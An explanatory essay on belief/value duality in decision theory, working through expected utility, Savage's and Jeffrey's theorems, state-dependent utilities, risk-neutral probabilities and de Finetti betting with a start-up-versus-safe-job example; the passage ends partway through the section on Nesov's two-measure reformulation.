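# Belief/value duality: utility functions and predictions as descriptions of an agent

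## What do a utility function and a set of predictions each say about an agent?

Belief/value duality is the idea that an agent's beliefs and values are, partly or wholly, two ways of writing down the same information. It belongs to decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person.

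Decision theorists normally describe an agent using probabilities, which represent what it believes, and a separate utility function, which represents what it wants by assigning a number to each outcome. Several results challenge this separation. Some show that the probabilities and the utility function can both change without changing the agent's behaviour. Others express a goal as a probability distribution, or show that the same behaviour fits many pairs of beliefs and values.

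The question matters outside mathematics because people treat beliefs and values very differently. Wei Dai points out in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* that we readily call a belief right or wrong but are much more hesitant to say so of a value. If a change of notation can move something between beliefs and values, we need to justify treating them differently.

### A start-up and a safe job

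Suppose an engineer must choose between joining a start-up and taking a safe job. She thinks the start-up has a 0.1 chance of success. Joining it would be worth 9 units of utility to her if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while the safe job is worth 1 whether or not the start-up succeeds.

| Outcome | Probability if she joins the start-up | Probability if she takes the job | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
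| The start-up succeeds with her in it | 0.1 | 0 | 9 |
| The start-up fails with her in it | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| She works in the safe job | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two middle columns hold her world model, meaning her probabilities for which world she is in and for how outcomes depend on what she does. The last column is her utility function. To combine them she takes the expected utility of each act, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with their probabilities as weights:

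EU(act) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the act) × (utility of the outcome)

The expected utility of the start-up is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9, and that of the job is 1 × 1 = 1. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore takes the job.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that many theorists read a probability as a person's degree of confidence, but that one can also read it as an objective chance or as the confidence that the evidence warrants, and the formula works the same way on each reading. Theorists also disagree about what "given the act" should mean. Evidential decision theorists use the ordinary conditional probability, roughly what the engineer would expect on learning that she had joined. Causal decision theorists count only what joining would bring about. These two readings can give different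 probabilities when a choice is evidence about the state of the world, but they agree here because the engineer's choice tells her nothing about the market.

Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that utility differs from money, using the example of a lottery ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it and a pauper may not, so the same prizes must have different values for the two of them. On the usual modern reading, utility measures preference, which need not be based on pleasure or self-interest. A person who would rather give money away than spend it on dinners assigns giving the higher number.

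A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does after each possible history, but not why. If the engineer decides once, with no news beforehand, her policy is a single act. If she will first hear whether an investor has committed, her policy might be to join if the investor has committed and otherwise to take the job. Neither policy contains the numbers 0.1 or 9, so an observer who sees only the policy has to infer the table from it.

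### What the numbers mean

The size of a utility means nothing on its own. If we double every number in the engineer's last column and add 3, success is worth 21, failure 3 and the job 5. The start-up now has an expected utility of 4.8, which is still less than the job's 5, so she still takes the job. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and then adding a constant, called a positive linear transformation, never changes an agent's choices. It is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, because the unit and the zero point are conventions.

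The ratios between the gaps in utility affect which choice is best. If the value of success rises from 9 to 12 and the other values stay the same, success is still the best outcome, followed by the job and then failure, but the expected utility of the start-up is now 1.2 and she should join. A ranking of outcomes alone is therefore not enough information for decisions under uncertainty.

The theory does not require the engineer to have the table in their head. Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, stresses that the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which act to choose but leaves open how the agent arrives at it. The agent can use habit or a rule of thumb, which may even work better because calculation takes time. Carlsmith (2022) writes in *On expected utility* that an outsider could construct a probability assignment and a utility function for an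 ideally rational agent, such that an expected-utility maximiser with both would make the same choices.

Once an agent's preferences are fixed, Carlsmith argues, saying that a utility function fits them is a substantive claim, because some preferences fit no utility function. If someone prefers puppies to flowers, flowers to mud and mud to puppies, no assignment of numbers can match their preferences, because the number for puppies would have to be higher than itself. The claim can sound empty when the preferences aren't fixed, since one could describe even a rock as maximising a utility function that values sitting still. Carlsmith leaves open the hard question of whether a physical system has preferences at all, and which ones.

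Probabilities and utilities are also similar in form, since both assign a number to each possible world, and this is much of the reason duality is possible. Schwarz imagines a robot with opinions about just 50 logically independent propositions. These can be true or false in 2^50 combinations, so there are a little over a quadrillion possible worlds. Without simplifying assumptions, the robot needs one number per world for its beliefs and another for its values. The formal differences are small. Probabilities cannot be negative and must sum to 1. Utilities have neither constraint, but their unit and zero point are arbitrary.

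### From preferences to probabilities and utilities

If probabilities and utilities are only a description of an agent, using them needs a justification, which representation theorems provide. Each theorem sets out axioms that an agent's preferences between options should obey, and proves that any preferences obeying them can be described by probabilities and utilities. It also shows to what extent those probabilities and utilities are unique.

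John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1944. Their options are lotteries, which come with the probabilities already attached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
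- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) exactly when the agent can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of scale and zero point.

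Continuity also lets us measure utility. If we set failure at 0 and success at 9, we can ask the engineer what chance of success would make the start-up exactly as good to her as the safe job. If she answers one in nine, the job must be worth 1, since 1/9 × 9 = 1. Her actual chance of success is 0.1, slightly less than one in nine, so she turns the start-up down.

Independence is the axiom people most conspicuously violate. Maurice Allais devised the standard case in the 1950s. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so these choices together violate Independence, and no utility function over the sums of money fits both. Dai thinks this axiom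 makes it possible to split preferences into beliefs and values, because it lets an agent value each possible world separately and then take a weighted average. He considers it an open puzzle why human preferences should come even close to satisfying it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, which works less well for start-ups than for roulette, where the odds are known. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both probabilities and utilities. It starts with states of the world, which the agent cannot control, and outcomes, which the agent cares about. An act is any assignment of outcomes to states. The agent's bets then reveal its beliefs. Suppose the engineer can choose between a prize if the start-up succeeds and the same prize if someone draws a red ball from an urn in which ten of the hundred balls are red. If she prefers to bet on the urn, she thinks success is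 less likely than a red ball. If she is indifferent, she thinks they are equally likely, so her probability of success is 0.1.

Savage's axioms ensure that comparisons like these are consistent and fine-grained enough to determine a probability for every event. From preferences alone he obtains exactly one probability function, together with a utility function that is again unique up to scale and zero point. Behaviour therefore seems to determine both what the agent believes and what it wants, so that we could not change the beliefs we attribute to it and compensate by changing the wants.

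The result is less secure than it looks, because the method for inferring the engineer's beliefs assumes that the prize is worth the same to her in every state of the world, which is an assumption about her values. Savage's theory also requires the agent to have preferences over acts that nobody could perform. For every outcome there must be an act that produces it in every state, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that no act could bring total bliss for everyone in a state where a meteor has wiped out the human race. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory doesn't need such acts, but in his theory preferences no longer determine a single probability function.

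An agent may also fit a description without having the beliefs and desires it mentions. If we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility, we can also describe it in other ways, with different "beliefs" and a different rule for combining them with its "desires". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants this but replies that the expected-utility description is still the best explanation of the agent's preferences, and so the most likely to identify its real attitudes. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on an argument about explanation that the theorem does not supply.

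### Two meanings of "the agent's predictions"

So far "beliefs" has meant the engineer's world model, which gives probabilities conditional on her actions. For example, if she joins, success has probability 0.1. The model doesn't predict whether she will join.

"Predictions" can also mean forecasts of what will actually happen, including what the agent will do. The engineer who takes the safe job, and knows that she will, forecasts that outcome with probability 1. A colleague has the same world model, but success is worth 12 to him. He will join, so he forecasts success at 0.1, failure at 0.9 and the safe job at 0. The two agree about every fact of the market and about what each act would lead to, so their forecasts differ only because their values do.

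A forecast of this kind carries information about goals, but only indirectly. The colleague gives failure a probability of 0.9, even though he does not want to fail. To express a goal directly, we have to replace the forecast with a target distribution, a probability distribution that gives better outcomes higher probability, and assume that the agent acts to make outcomes match it. Active inference, a theory in which agents act so that their observations match what their model predicts, is based on this assumption.

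Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum's *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* describes one version of such a theory as "optimistic". Its agents predict that they will observe outcomes favourable to them, and the mismatch between prediction and reality drives them to act. Direction of fit is an old philosophical test for telling this sort of prediction from an ordinary belief. An agent ought to revise a belief that doesn't match the world, but has reason to change the world when it doesn't match a desire. If the colleague predicts that his firm will succeed and the sales figures are dreadful, he can lower his estimate or work harder. If he refuses to lower it and works to make it true, the estimate functions as a desire, even if we call it a prediction.

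Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should make predictions about its own choices. Jeffrey's theory assigns probabilities to acts as it does to everything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object that someone freely deciding whether to do something should not consult her beliefs about whether she will do it. Their objection doesn't apply to a world model, because a world model needs only the probabilities of outcomes given each act.

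Much of the confusion about beliefs and values comes from failing to distinguish world models from forecasts. David Lewis, as quoted by Junker and colleagues, held that "any values can go with any credences" (degrees of belief). This is very plausible for world models, as the two engineers illustrate, but it fails for forecasts, because a confident forecast of joining the start-up is not compatible with every utility function. The slogan that an agent's goals are nothing but its predictions has some chance of being true if "predictions" includes a target distribution, but almost none if it means only the world model.

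### Three claims under one name

Writers use "duality" for at least three claims about beliefs and values. The first is that an agent's probabilities and utilities can both change, each compensating for the other, without changing its behaviour. The second is that anything expressed as a utility function can be expressed as a probability distribution instead, or the reverse. The third is that beliefs and values are paired mathematical objects, each determined by its action on the other.

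Under the trade-off claim, an agent still has both a utility function and predictions, but we cannot use its behaviour to separate them. Translation is more ambitious, because if it succeeds completely, we need only one kind of object to describe the agent. Dai credits Vladimir Nesov with observing that preferences which fit a probability function and a utility function also fit two probability functions, and that we can then mix the two until it is unclear which represents belief.

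A utility function and a probability distribution can be paired to give a number, the expected utility. The engineer's utility function therefore assigns a number to every distribution over her three outcomes, and a fixed distribution assigns a number to every utility function. The expected utilities of all distributions are enough to recover the utility function exactly, and the expected values of all utility functions under one distribution are enough to recover that distribution. *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities*, an essay that builds on a pairing of this sort, notes that utilities in its setting lose their usual meaning and serve as a second set of coordinates for the same facts. The pairing implies nothing about psychology, so proving it does not by itself support the claim that wanting is a form of believing.

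### Entropy, cross-entropy and relative entropy

Translating goals into probabilities requires a way to measure how far one distribution is from another. Information theory provides one, starting from the number of bits needed to report what happened. An efficient code gives likely outcomes short codewords and unlikely outcomes long ones. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit (one yes-or-no digit), and each halving of the probability adds another bit, so an outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

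Entropy is the average code length per outcome when the code is matched to the distribution the outcomes come from. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is more predictable, and its entropy is about 0.47 bits per toss. A toss encoded separately needs at least one binary digit, but encoding long runs of tosses together can bring the average close to 0.47 digits per toss.

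Cross-entropy is the average number of bits used per outcome when outcomes come from one distribution and the code is designed for another. Someone who reports tosses of the biased coin with a code designed for a fair one uses 1 bit per toss. Relative entropy, also called KL divergence after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, is the average number of extra bits this mismatch adds. It equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the true distribution, here 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per toss, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

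Relative entropy depends on the order of the two distributions. If a fair coin is reported with a code designed for the biased coin, heads takes about 0.15 bits and tails about 3.32. The average is 1.74 bits, which is 0.74 more than a fair coin needs. In the reverse case, the waste is 0.53 bits. Relative entropy is therefore not a distance in the everyday sense, and anyone using it in a theory has to specify which distribution describes the world and which describes the code.

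Cross-entropy and expected utility are both probability-weighted averages of a number attached to each outcome. The number is a codeword's length in cross-entropy and a measure of worth in expected utility. In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues present a theory of action in which the agent has a prior belief that its actions will minimise the relative entropy between the states it desires and the states it can attain.

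## Can a change in utilities cancel a change in probabilities?

Yes, provided the change in utilities can differ from one state of the world to another. The engineer choosing between a start-up and a safe job is unsure which of two states she is in, one where the start-up would succeed or one where it would fail. Write p(s) for her probability of state s, and u(s, a) for the utility she gets if she chooses act a in that state. The expected utility of an act is a sum over states:

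EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(s, a)

Each term in an act's expected utility is a probability times a utility, so multiplying one by a number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the term unchanged. We can therefore pick any positive number k(s) for each state, multiply p(s) by it, and divide every utility in that state by it. If the new weights don't add up to 1, we can divide them all by their total. This divides every act's expected utility by the same amount, so it doesn't change which act is best.

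Suppose we describe the engineer as an optimist who gives success a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1. Then k must be 9 for success and 1/9 for failure.

| | Start-up would succeed | Start-up would fail | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Original utility of joining | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Original utility of the job | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewritten probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
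| Rewritten utility of joining | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Rewritten utility of the job | 1/9 | 9 | 1 |

The optimist also takes the job, and prefers it by the same margin. Her tastes are odd, since the job is worth 81 times as much to her if the start-up she turned down would have failed. Decision theorists call this state-dependent utility, because the value of the same prize depends on the state of the world.

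The right choice of k turns the engineer's probabilities into any others that assign nonzero probability to the same states. A state with probability zero stays at zero, because zero times k is zero. The comparison between acts within a single state also stays the same. If the start-up would succeed, joining is worth nine times as much as the job in both halves of the table.

Thomas Kwa gives a more everyday example of the trade-off in his post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*. Two billionaires, April and Autumn, used to fund malaria prevention because they put the expected value of AI alignment research at only 100,000 lives. They thought it had a 0.001% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. April now thinks the research has a 10% chance of working. Autumn still thinks the chance is 0.001%, but moral arguments about future generations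 have persuaded her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Both now put the expected value of the research at 1 billion lives and fund it. Kwa concludes that we cannot tell from their behaviour alone which of them changed her beliefs and which changed her values.

### New evidence and the 164% objection

It is easy to make the original engineer and the optimist agree on one choice, so a better test is whether they still agree after they learn something. Suppose an investor would commit money with probability 0.8 if the start-up will succeed and 0.4 if it will fail. The investor commits, and both agents update by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the evidence in that state and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

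The original engineer's weights become 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for success and 0.9 for failure, so her probability of success rises to 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. Joining is now worth (0.2/1.1) × 9, or about 1.64, and the job is worth 1, so she joins.

The optimist's weights become 1.8 and 0.1, so her probability of success is 1.8/1.9, or about 0.947. Joining is worth 0.947 to her, and the job is worth 0.947 × 1/9 + 0.053 × 9, or about 0.579, so she joins as well. The ratio between the two values is 0.947/0.579, or about 1.64, the same as for the other agent.

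This holds for other numbers too, because Bayes' rule only multiplies each state's probability by another factor, so k(s) still cancels against the 1/k(s) in the utilities. The two agents rescale by different totals (1.1 and 1.9), but each uses the same total for every act, so rescaling doesn't change how she ranks them.

The two agents also agree about plans made in advance. The plan "join if the investor commits, otherwise take the job" has an expected utility of 1.28 for both, even though the original engineer assigns probability 0.44 to the investor committing and the optimist assigns 0.76.

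A commenter on Kwa's post argues that the trade-off breaks down at this point. The commenter would be more comfortable believing in a 90% chance of making $1 billion than in a 10% chance of making $9 billion, and asks why we can't use wrong probabilities in real life. Suppose the true chance is 10%, and we then see evidence that is twice as likely if the venture succeeds as if it fails. The true chance rises to about 18%, and the expected profit rises from $0.9 billion to $1.64 billion. The false 90% rises only to about 95%. With the prize fixed at $1 billion, the probability would have to be 164% to give the same expected profit.

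The arithmetic is right, but the commenter rescaled one payoff and left the alternatives unchanged. If the job stays at 1 in both states, the optimist compares 0.947 with 1 after the good news and wrongly turns the start-up down. In the full rewriting, the start-up's value doesn't need to reach 1.64, because the job's value falls to 0.579. The commenter also calculates that the impossible probability could go as high as 900%, which happens when success has become certain. In that case the optimist values joining at 1 and the job at 1/9, which gives the required ratio of nine to one.

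The same comments also raise stronger, practical objections. A person with limited reasoning ability who inflates one probability will distort her estimates of related things, as the optimist's 0.76 for the investor illustrates. We also have no better way to make good decisions than to get the probabilities and the utilities right separately. Another commenter points out that a person who already has a billion dollars gains little from eight more, so the two gambles are not equally good in the first place. The rescaling applies to utilities, not sums of money.

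New evidence can make April and Autumn choose differently. Suppose a finding is ten times as likely if alignment research can work than if it can't. April's probability rises from 10% to about 53%, so she now values the research at 5.3 billion lives. Autumn's rises from 0.001% to about 0.01%, so she now values it at 10 billion. If they could instead choose a different project that is sure to save 7 billion lives, April would take it and Autumn would not. For the two to match in every choice, Autumn would also have to value the malaria grant 10,000 times as highly as April does in the state where the research works, and nothing in the story suggests that she does. Kwa is right that any given action fits many combinations of beliefs and values, but a series of choices can rule out many of those combinations.

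### Why Savage's theorem does not settle the matter

Savage's theorem yields a single probability function only because it assumes that a prize has the same utility in every state, an assumption that rules out the optimist without argument.

Savage's method of reading beliefs from bets cannot distinguish the optimist from the engineer. The engineer was indifferent between betting on the start-up and betting on the urn with ten red balls in a hundred. Suppose the prize for either bet is worth 1 to the engineer. To the optimist, it is worth 1/9 if the start-up would succeed and 9 if it would fail. Her bet on the start-up has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. Her bet on the urn pays out one time in ten whatever happens to the start-up, so its expected utility is 0.1 × (0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 9) = 0.1. She is also indifferent, so an observer using Savage's method would record her probability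 of success as 0.1, although we stipulated that it was 0.9.

Savage's axioms require an agent to rank prizes the same way in every state. The optimist does so, because dividing all the utilities in a state by the same positive number changes how much is at stake there but not the ranking. Edi Karni, in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, therefore describes the further assumption that a constant prize has the same utility in every state as having no behavioural content. The axioms do not imply this assumption, and without it infinitely many probability functions fit the same preferences.

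Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made the point with currencies in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). In a two-state version of their example, a dollar buys 100 yen in the first state and 200 yen in the second. An agent is indifferent between receiving a dollar in the first state and receiving a dollar in the second. If dollars have constant utility, she must think the states equally likely. But she is also indifferent between 100 yen in the first state and 200 yen in the second, so if yen have constant utility, she must think the first state twice as likely, with a probability of 2/3. Her choices are the same in both descriptions. The probability we ascribe to her depends on which currency we treat as stable, and we can't settle that by observing further bets in either currency.

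Herman Rubin reached a similar result in 1987 from a weak set of axioms for rational behaviour. An agent who obeys them maximises a weighted sum over states, but the axioms do not determine how each term divides into a probability and a utility.

Such cases can arise in practice because people do have state-dependent utilities. In a 1971 letter to Savage, Robert Aumann described a man whose wife is about to have an operation that he believes she has an even chance of surviving. The man can bet $100 on her survival or $100 on the toss of a coin. He may well prefer the first bet, because money would mean little to him without her. Savage's method would then assign him a probability above one half that she survives, even though he believes the chance is even.

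### Can anything separate the two descriptions?

One reply is to ask about hypothetical choices. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, add an axiom that ties an agent's actual preferences to those she would have if the states had stipulated probabilities. If the engineer supposes that success and failure are equally likely, joining is worth 4.5 to her and the job 1, so she would join. On the same supposition, joining is worth 0.5 to the optimist and the job about 4.56, so she would take the job. The stipulation exposes the difference in their utilities because it gives both agents the same probabilities. Evidence can't expose it, because evidence only multiplies the probabilities they already have.

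The method works if we count the engineer's answers as data. Her actions cannot show what she would do with beliefs she doesn't hold, so we have to rely on her ability to imagine having them and her honesty in reporting what she would do. It would be about as reasonable to ask her directly how likely she thinks success is.

Another reply uses choices that influence the state. The economist Jacques Drèze developed a theory along these lines. Suppose the engineer could bring in a co-founder who would double the chance of success to 0.2. Joining is then worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 to her, against 1 for the job, so she joins. The optimist values success at only 1, so however likely it becomes, joining can't be worth more to her than the job, which is also worth 1. She would need a probability of 180% to value joining at 1.8. The commenter's complaint failed for evidence because news changes the probabilities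 behind every option at once. It succeeds here because the co-founder changes them for only one option, so the rescaling no longer affects all acts equally.

We can still describe her as an optimist if we let her utilities depend on the act as well as the state. She might believe that a co-founder leaves the chance of success at 0.9, but value success with a co-founder at 2 instead of 1. Joining is then worth 1.8 again. To rule this out, we have to assume that success is worth the same to her however she achieves it. In many cases that is more plausible than assuming a prize is worth the same in every state, but it is still an assumption about her values. The argument also depends on keeping states separate from acts. Jeffrey's theory drops that separation and allows a different way of mixing probability with value.

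The remaining reply is that we should prefer the simpler description. The original description needs only one number for the worth of the job, while the optimist's needs one for every state, and a realistic problem may have thousands of states. Those extra numbers aren't independent facts about the engineer's tastes. In each state, we multiply the job's utility by the original probability divided by the new one, so the rewritten utilities still contain the beliefs we claimed to have removed. This is a good reason to prefer the original description of the engineer, whose job has nothing to do with the start-up. But choosing the simplest description would mislead us about the husband in Aumann's example, because it would wrongly assume that his utilities don't depend on his wife's survival.

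### Probabilities adjusted for risk in finance

Traders in financial markets routinely use the same rescaling. They often price products as if losses were more likely than they know them to be, because this makes the mathematics easier. Kwa mentions an investor, Bart, who holds bonds instead of stocks. He might do so because the money is his retirement fund and losing it would hurt him badly, or because he grew up during a financial crash and overestimates the chance of a loss.

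The relevant number is the marginal utility of money, meaning the utility of one more dollar. It is usually higher in bad times, when people have fewer dollars. If m(s) is an investor's marginal utility in state s, then her risk-neutral probability for that state is

π(s) = p(s) × m(s) / Σ p(t) × m(t)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the states. This is the k(s) rescaling with k(s) = m(s). Dividing utilities by m(s) makes an extra dollar worth the same in every state, so for small transactions the investor can add up dollars as if she did not care about risk. Her attitude to risk has moved into the probabilities.

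Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, work through an example with two states. A share will be worth $36 in a good state and $12 in a bad one, its price today is $20, and risk-free bonds pay 8% interest. If both states have a probability of 0.5, the share will be worth $24 on average. At 8% interest this comes to $22.22 today, so the share looks cheap. It is cheap because it pays most when investors least need the money. To find the risk-neutral probability π of the good state, set the price equal to the average payoff discounted at 8%:

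20 = (36π + 12(1 − π)) / 1.08

This gives π = 0.4. If the true probability is 0.5, a dollar in the bad state must be worth 1.5 times as much as a dollar in the good state. But the price also fits an investor who thinks the good state has a probability of 0.4 and values dollars equally in both states, or one who thinks it has a probability of 0.8 and values a dollar six times as highly in the bad state. We cannot tell from the share price alone which of them set it.

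For many purposes this doesn't matter. In the same example, a company is considering a factory that would be worth $180 in the good state and $60 in the bad one. It can pay for the right to wait a year, see which state has occurred, and then decide whether to invest $112.32. It would invest in the good state, gaining $67.68, and do nothing in the bad state. The risk-neutral value of this right is 0.4 × 67.68 / 1.08, or $25.07.

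Someone who used the true probability of 0.5 and discounted at the share's expected return of 20% would value the right to wait at $28.20. That is too much, because anyone can copy the payoff for $25.07 by buying 2.82 shares for $56.40 and borrowing $31.33 of the cost at 8%. In the good state the shares are worth $101.52 and repaying the loan takes $33.84, which leaves $67.68. In the bad state the shares are worth exactly what the borrower owes, so nothing is left. A company that pays $28.20 is therefore overpaying, whatever it believes about the chance of the good state.

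### What an observer learns from bets

Bruno de Finetti proposed in 1937 to define a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. He proved that such prices obey the laws of probability exactly when no combination of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. If the engineer would pay 30 cents for a ticket on success and 80 cents for one on failure, a bookmaker can sell her both for $1.10 and pay out only $1. Economists call such a guaranteed profit arbitrage.

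De Finetti's prices measure belief alone only if a dollar is worth the same to the engineer in every state. Nau and McCardle argue that in general the prices measure her risk-neutral probability, and they cite Kadane and Winkler's 1988 finding that virtually any method of eliciting probabilities through transactions does the same when the person already has a stake in the event. Suppose the engineer has joined the start-up after all, still gives it a 0.1 chance of success, and would value a dollar three times as highly if it failed. Her price for a ticket that pays a dollar on success is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 3), or just under 4 cents. An observer who took this price as her probability would think her far more pessimistic than she is. To correct the figure, the observer would have to learn her utility function and her finances from something other than her bets.

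Changes in her price are just as hard to interpret. If she insures herself so fully against failure that a dollar is worth the same to her either way, the price rises to 10 cents without any news. If she buys no insurance but hears evidence that is three times as likely under success, it also rises to 10 cents. In Nau and McCardle's words, "learning would be indistinguishable from hedging". Trade can also make people's risk-neutral probabilities agree while their beliefs still differ. This happens in a market where they can bet on every state without trading costs. An optimist about the start-up buys tickets on its success, which makes an extra dollar in that state worth less to her, until her price matches everyone else's.

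In *De Finetti was Right* (2001), Robert Nau argues from this that there are only betting rates, and no numerical probabilities that measure pure belief unaffected by attitudes to money. In *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions* (2025), he objects that the usual way of separating belief from taste relies on the counterfactual assumption that a person could experience the same consequence in the same way in any state of the world. The husband in Aumann's example would have to imagine enjoying his $100 just as much if his wife died. Nau sees no need for the separation, since betting rates are enough to price assets and make decisions in a market.

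Risk-neutral probabilities are also enough for learning, under certain conditions. Nau has shown that an agent can update hers by Bayes' rule without identifying any "true" prior, as long as, given whether the hypothesis is true, she has no intrinsic interest in the experiment that supplies the evidence and no influence over it. The rescaling explains why. If the investor's commitment immediately made the engineer rich, the value of a dollar to her would change with the news, and k would depend on the evidence as well as the state. If she could talk the investor into committing, the probability of the evidence would depend on what she did.

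Nau is right that an observer who has only bets cannot recover pure belief from them, and that a trader seldom needs it. But this doesn't show that pure belief doesn't exist. A bank deciding whether to lend to a hundred start-ups like the engineer's wants to know how many will survive. If her beliefs are accurate, about ten will, but a bank that treated her ticket price of under 4 cents as a probability would expect fewer than four. The bank would do better to ask her for a forecast, which is evidence about belief that the betting argument leaves out.

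## Can probability and utility be mixed without changing any preference?

Probability and utility can be mixed without changing any preference in the decision theory that Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision*. The optimist who rewrote the engineer's probabilities state by state needed strange tastes to make up for her strange beliefs. In Jeffrey's theory, we can rewrite an agent's beliefs and keep her tastes fairly ordinary without changing how she ranks anything. But we have much less freedom in choosing the new beliefs, and they are strange in a different way.

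### Preferences between propositions

Savage kept acts, states and outcomes apart, whereas Jeffrey replaces all three with propositions. A proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "I join the start-up", "the start-up succeeds" and "I join and it succeeds" are all propositions, and the engineer has a probability P and a desirability V for each. The desirability of a proposition is the expected utility of the world given that it is true, so preferring A to B means that she would rather learn that A is true than that B is.

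As Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, the desirability of a proposition is a weighted average over the ways it could be true. If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose the engineer is undecided and gives herself a 0.5 chance of joining. "I join and it succeeds" then has probability 0.05 and desirability 9, and "I join and it fails" has probability 0.45 and desirability 0. The desirability of joining is 0.05 × 9 / 0.5 = 0.9, as before. If she gave herself a 0.8 chance of joining, the two probabilities would be 0.08 and 0.72, and the desirability would still be 0.9. Including these probabilities doesn't affect her choice, though Spohn and Levi may be right that she should not consult them while deliberating. The exception is an act she is certain she won't perform, which has probability 0 and makes the formula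 divide by zero.

None of Jeffrey's propositions is a final outcome. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with one of Savage's own examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp, and if she does she might drown, so how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these are. We can split any proposition further in this way, so its desirability always depends partly on beliefs. This makes it less surprising that we can change probabilities and desirabilities together without changing any preference.

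Unlike Savage's theory, Jeffrey's also doesn't require the agent to rank impossible acts, such as Broome's example of a gamble that makes tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss. Jeffrey only requires her to rank propositions given the probabilities she actually assigns them. He considered this his theory's main advantage, but it also gives an observer less information from which to infer her beliefs.

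Jeffrey's theory is evidential because desirability uses ordinary conditional probability. Broome illustrates the problem with a prisoner's dilemma played against a twin who thinks as you do. You each get 5 if you both act nicely and 1 if you both act nastily. If only one of you acts nastily, that player gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose you are 90% sure that your twin will do whatever you do. Acting nicely then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and acting nastily 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6, yet you get more by acting nastily whatever your twin does. Broome concludes that the theory may fail as a guide to action but works well as an account of value, since you would be right to be pleased if you learned that you were going to act nicely.

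### Two measures instead of a probability and a utility

Vladimir Nesov observed in 2009 that we can express an agent's preferences using two probability functions instead of a probability function and a utility function. Multiply each proposition's probability by its desirability and call the product Q, so that

Q(A) = P(A) × V(A) and V(A) = Q(A) / P(A)

If A and B cannot both be true, the Q of "A or B" is Q(A) + Q(B), as for probability. Mathematicians call any function that adds up like this a measure. If every desirability is positive, we can rescale Q so that it totals 1 and obeys all the laws of probability.

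To make the engineer's utilities positive, we can add 1 to each, which changes no preference.

| Proposition | P | Utility + 1 | Product | Q (product / 1.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She joins and the start-up succeeds | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.256 |
| She joins and the start-up fails | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.231 |
| She takes the job | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.513 |

Joining has a Q of 0.487 and a P of 0.5, so its ratio Q/P is 0.97. The job's ratio is 1.03, so the engineer takes the job. The columns P and Q together determine all her preferences, and she updates both by Bayes' rule when she learns something.

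We can now swap the two and treat Q as her beliefs. Her new desirabilities must put propositions in the same order as Q/P and must also average correctly under Q. −P/Q does both. Dividing by 1.95, which only changes the unit, gives −0.1 for success, −1 for failure and −0.5 for the job. Adding 1 to each gives 0.9, 0 and 0.5. The swapped engineer gives the start-up a 0.256/0.487, or about 0.53, probability of success if she joins. Joining is therefore worth 0.53 × 0.9, or about 0.47, to her, and the job is worth 0.5, so she also takes the job.

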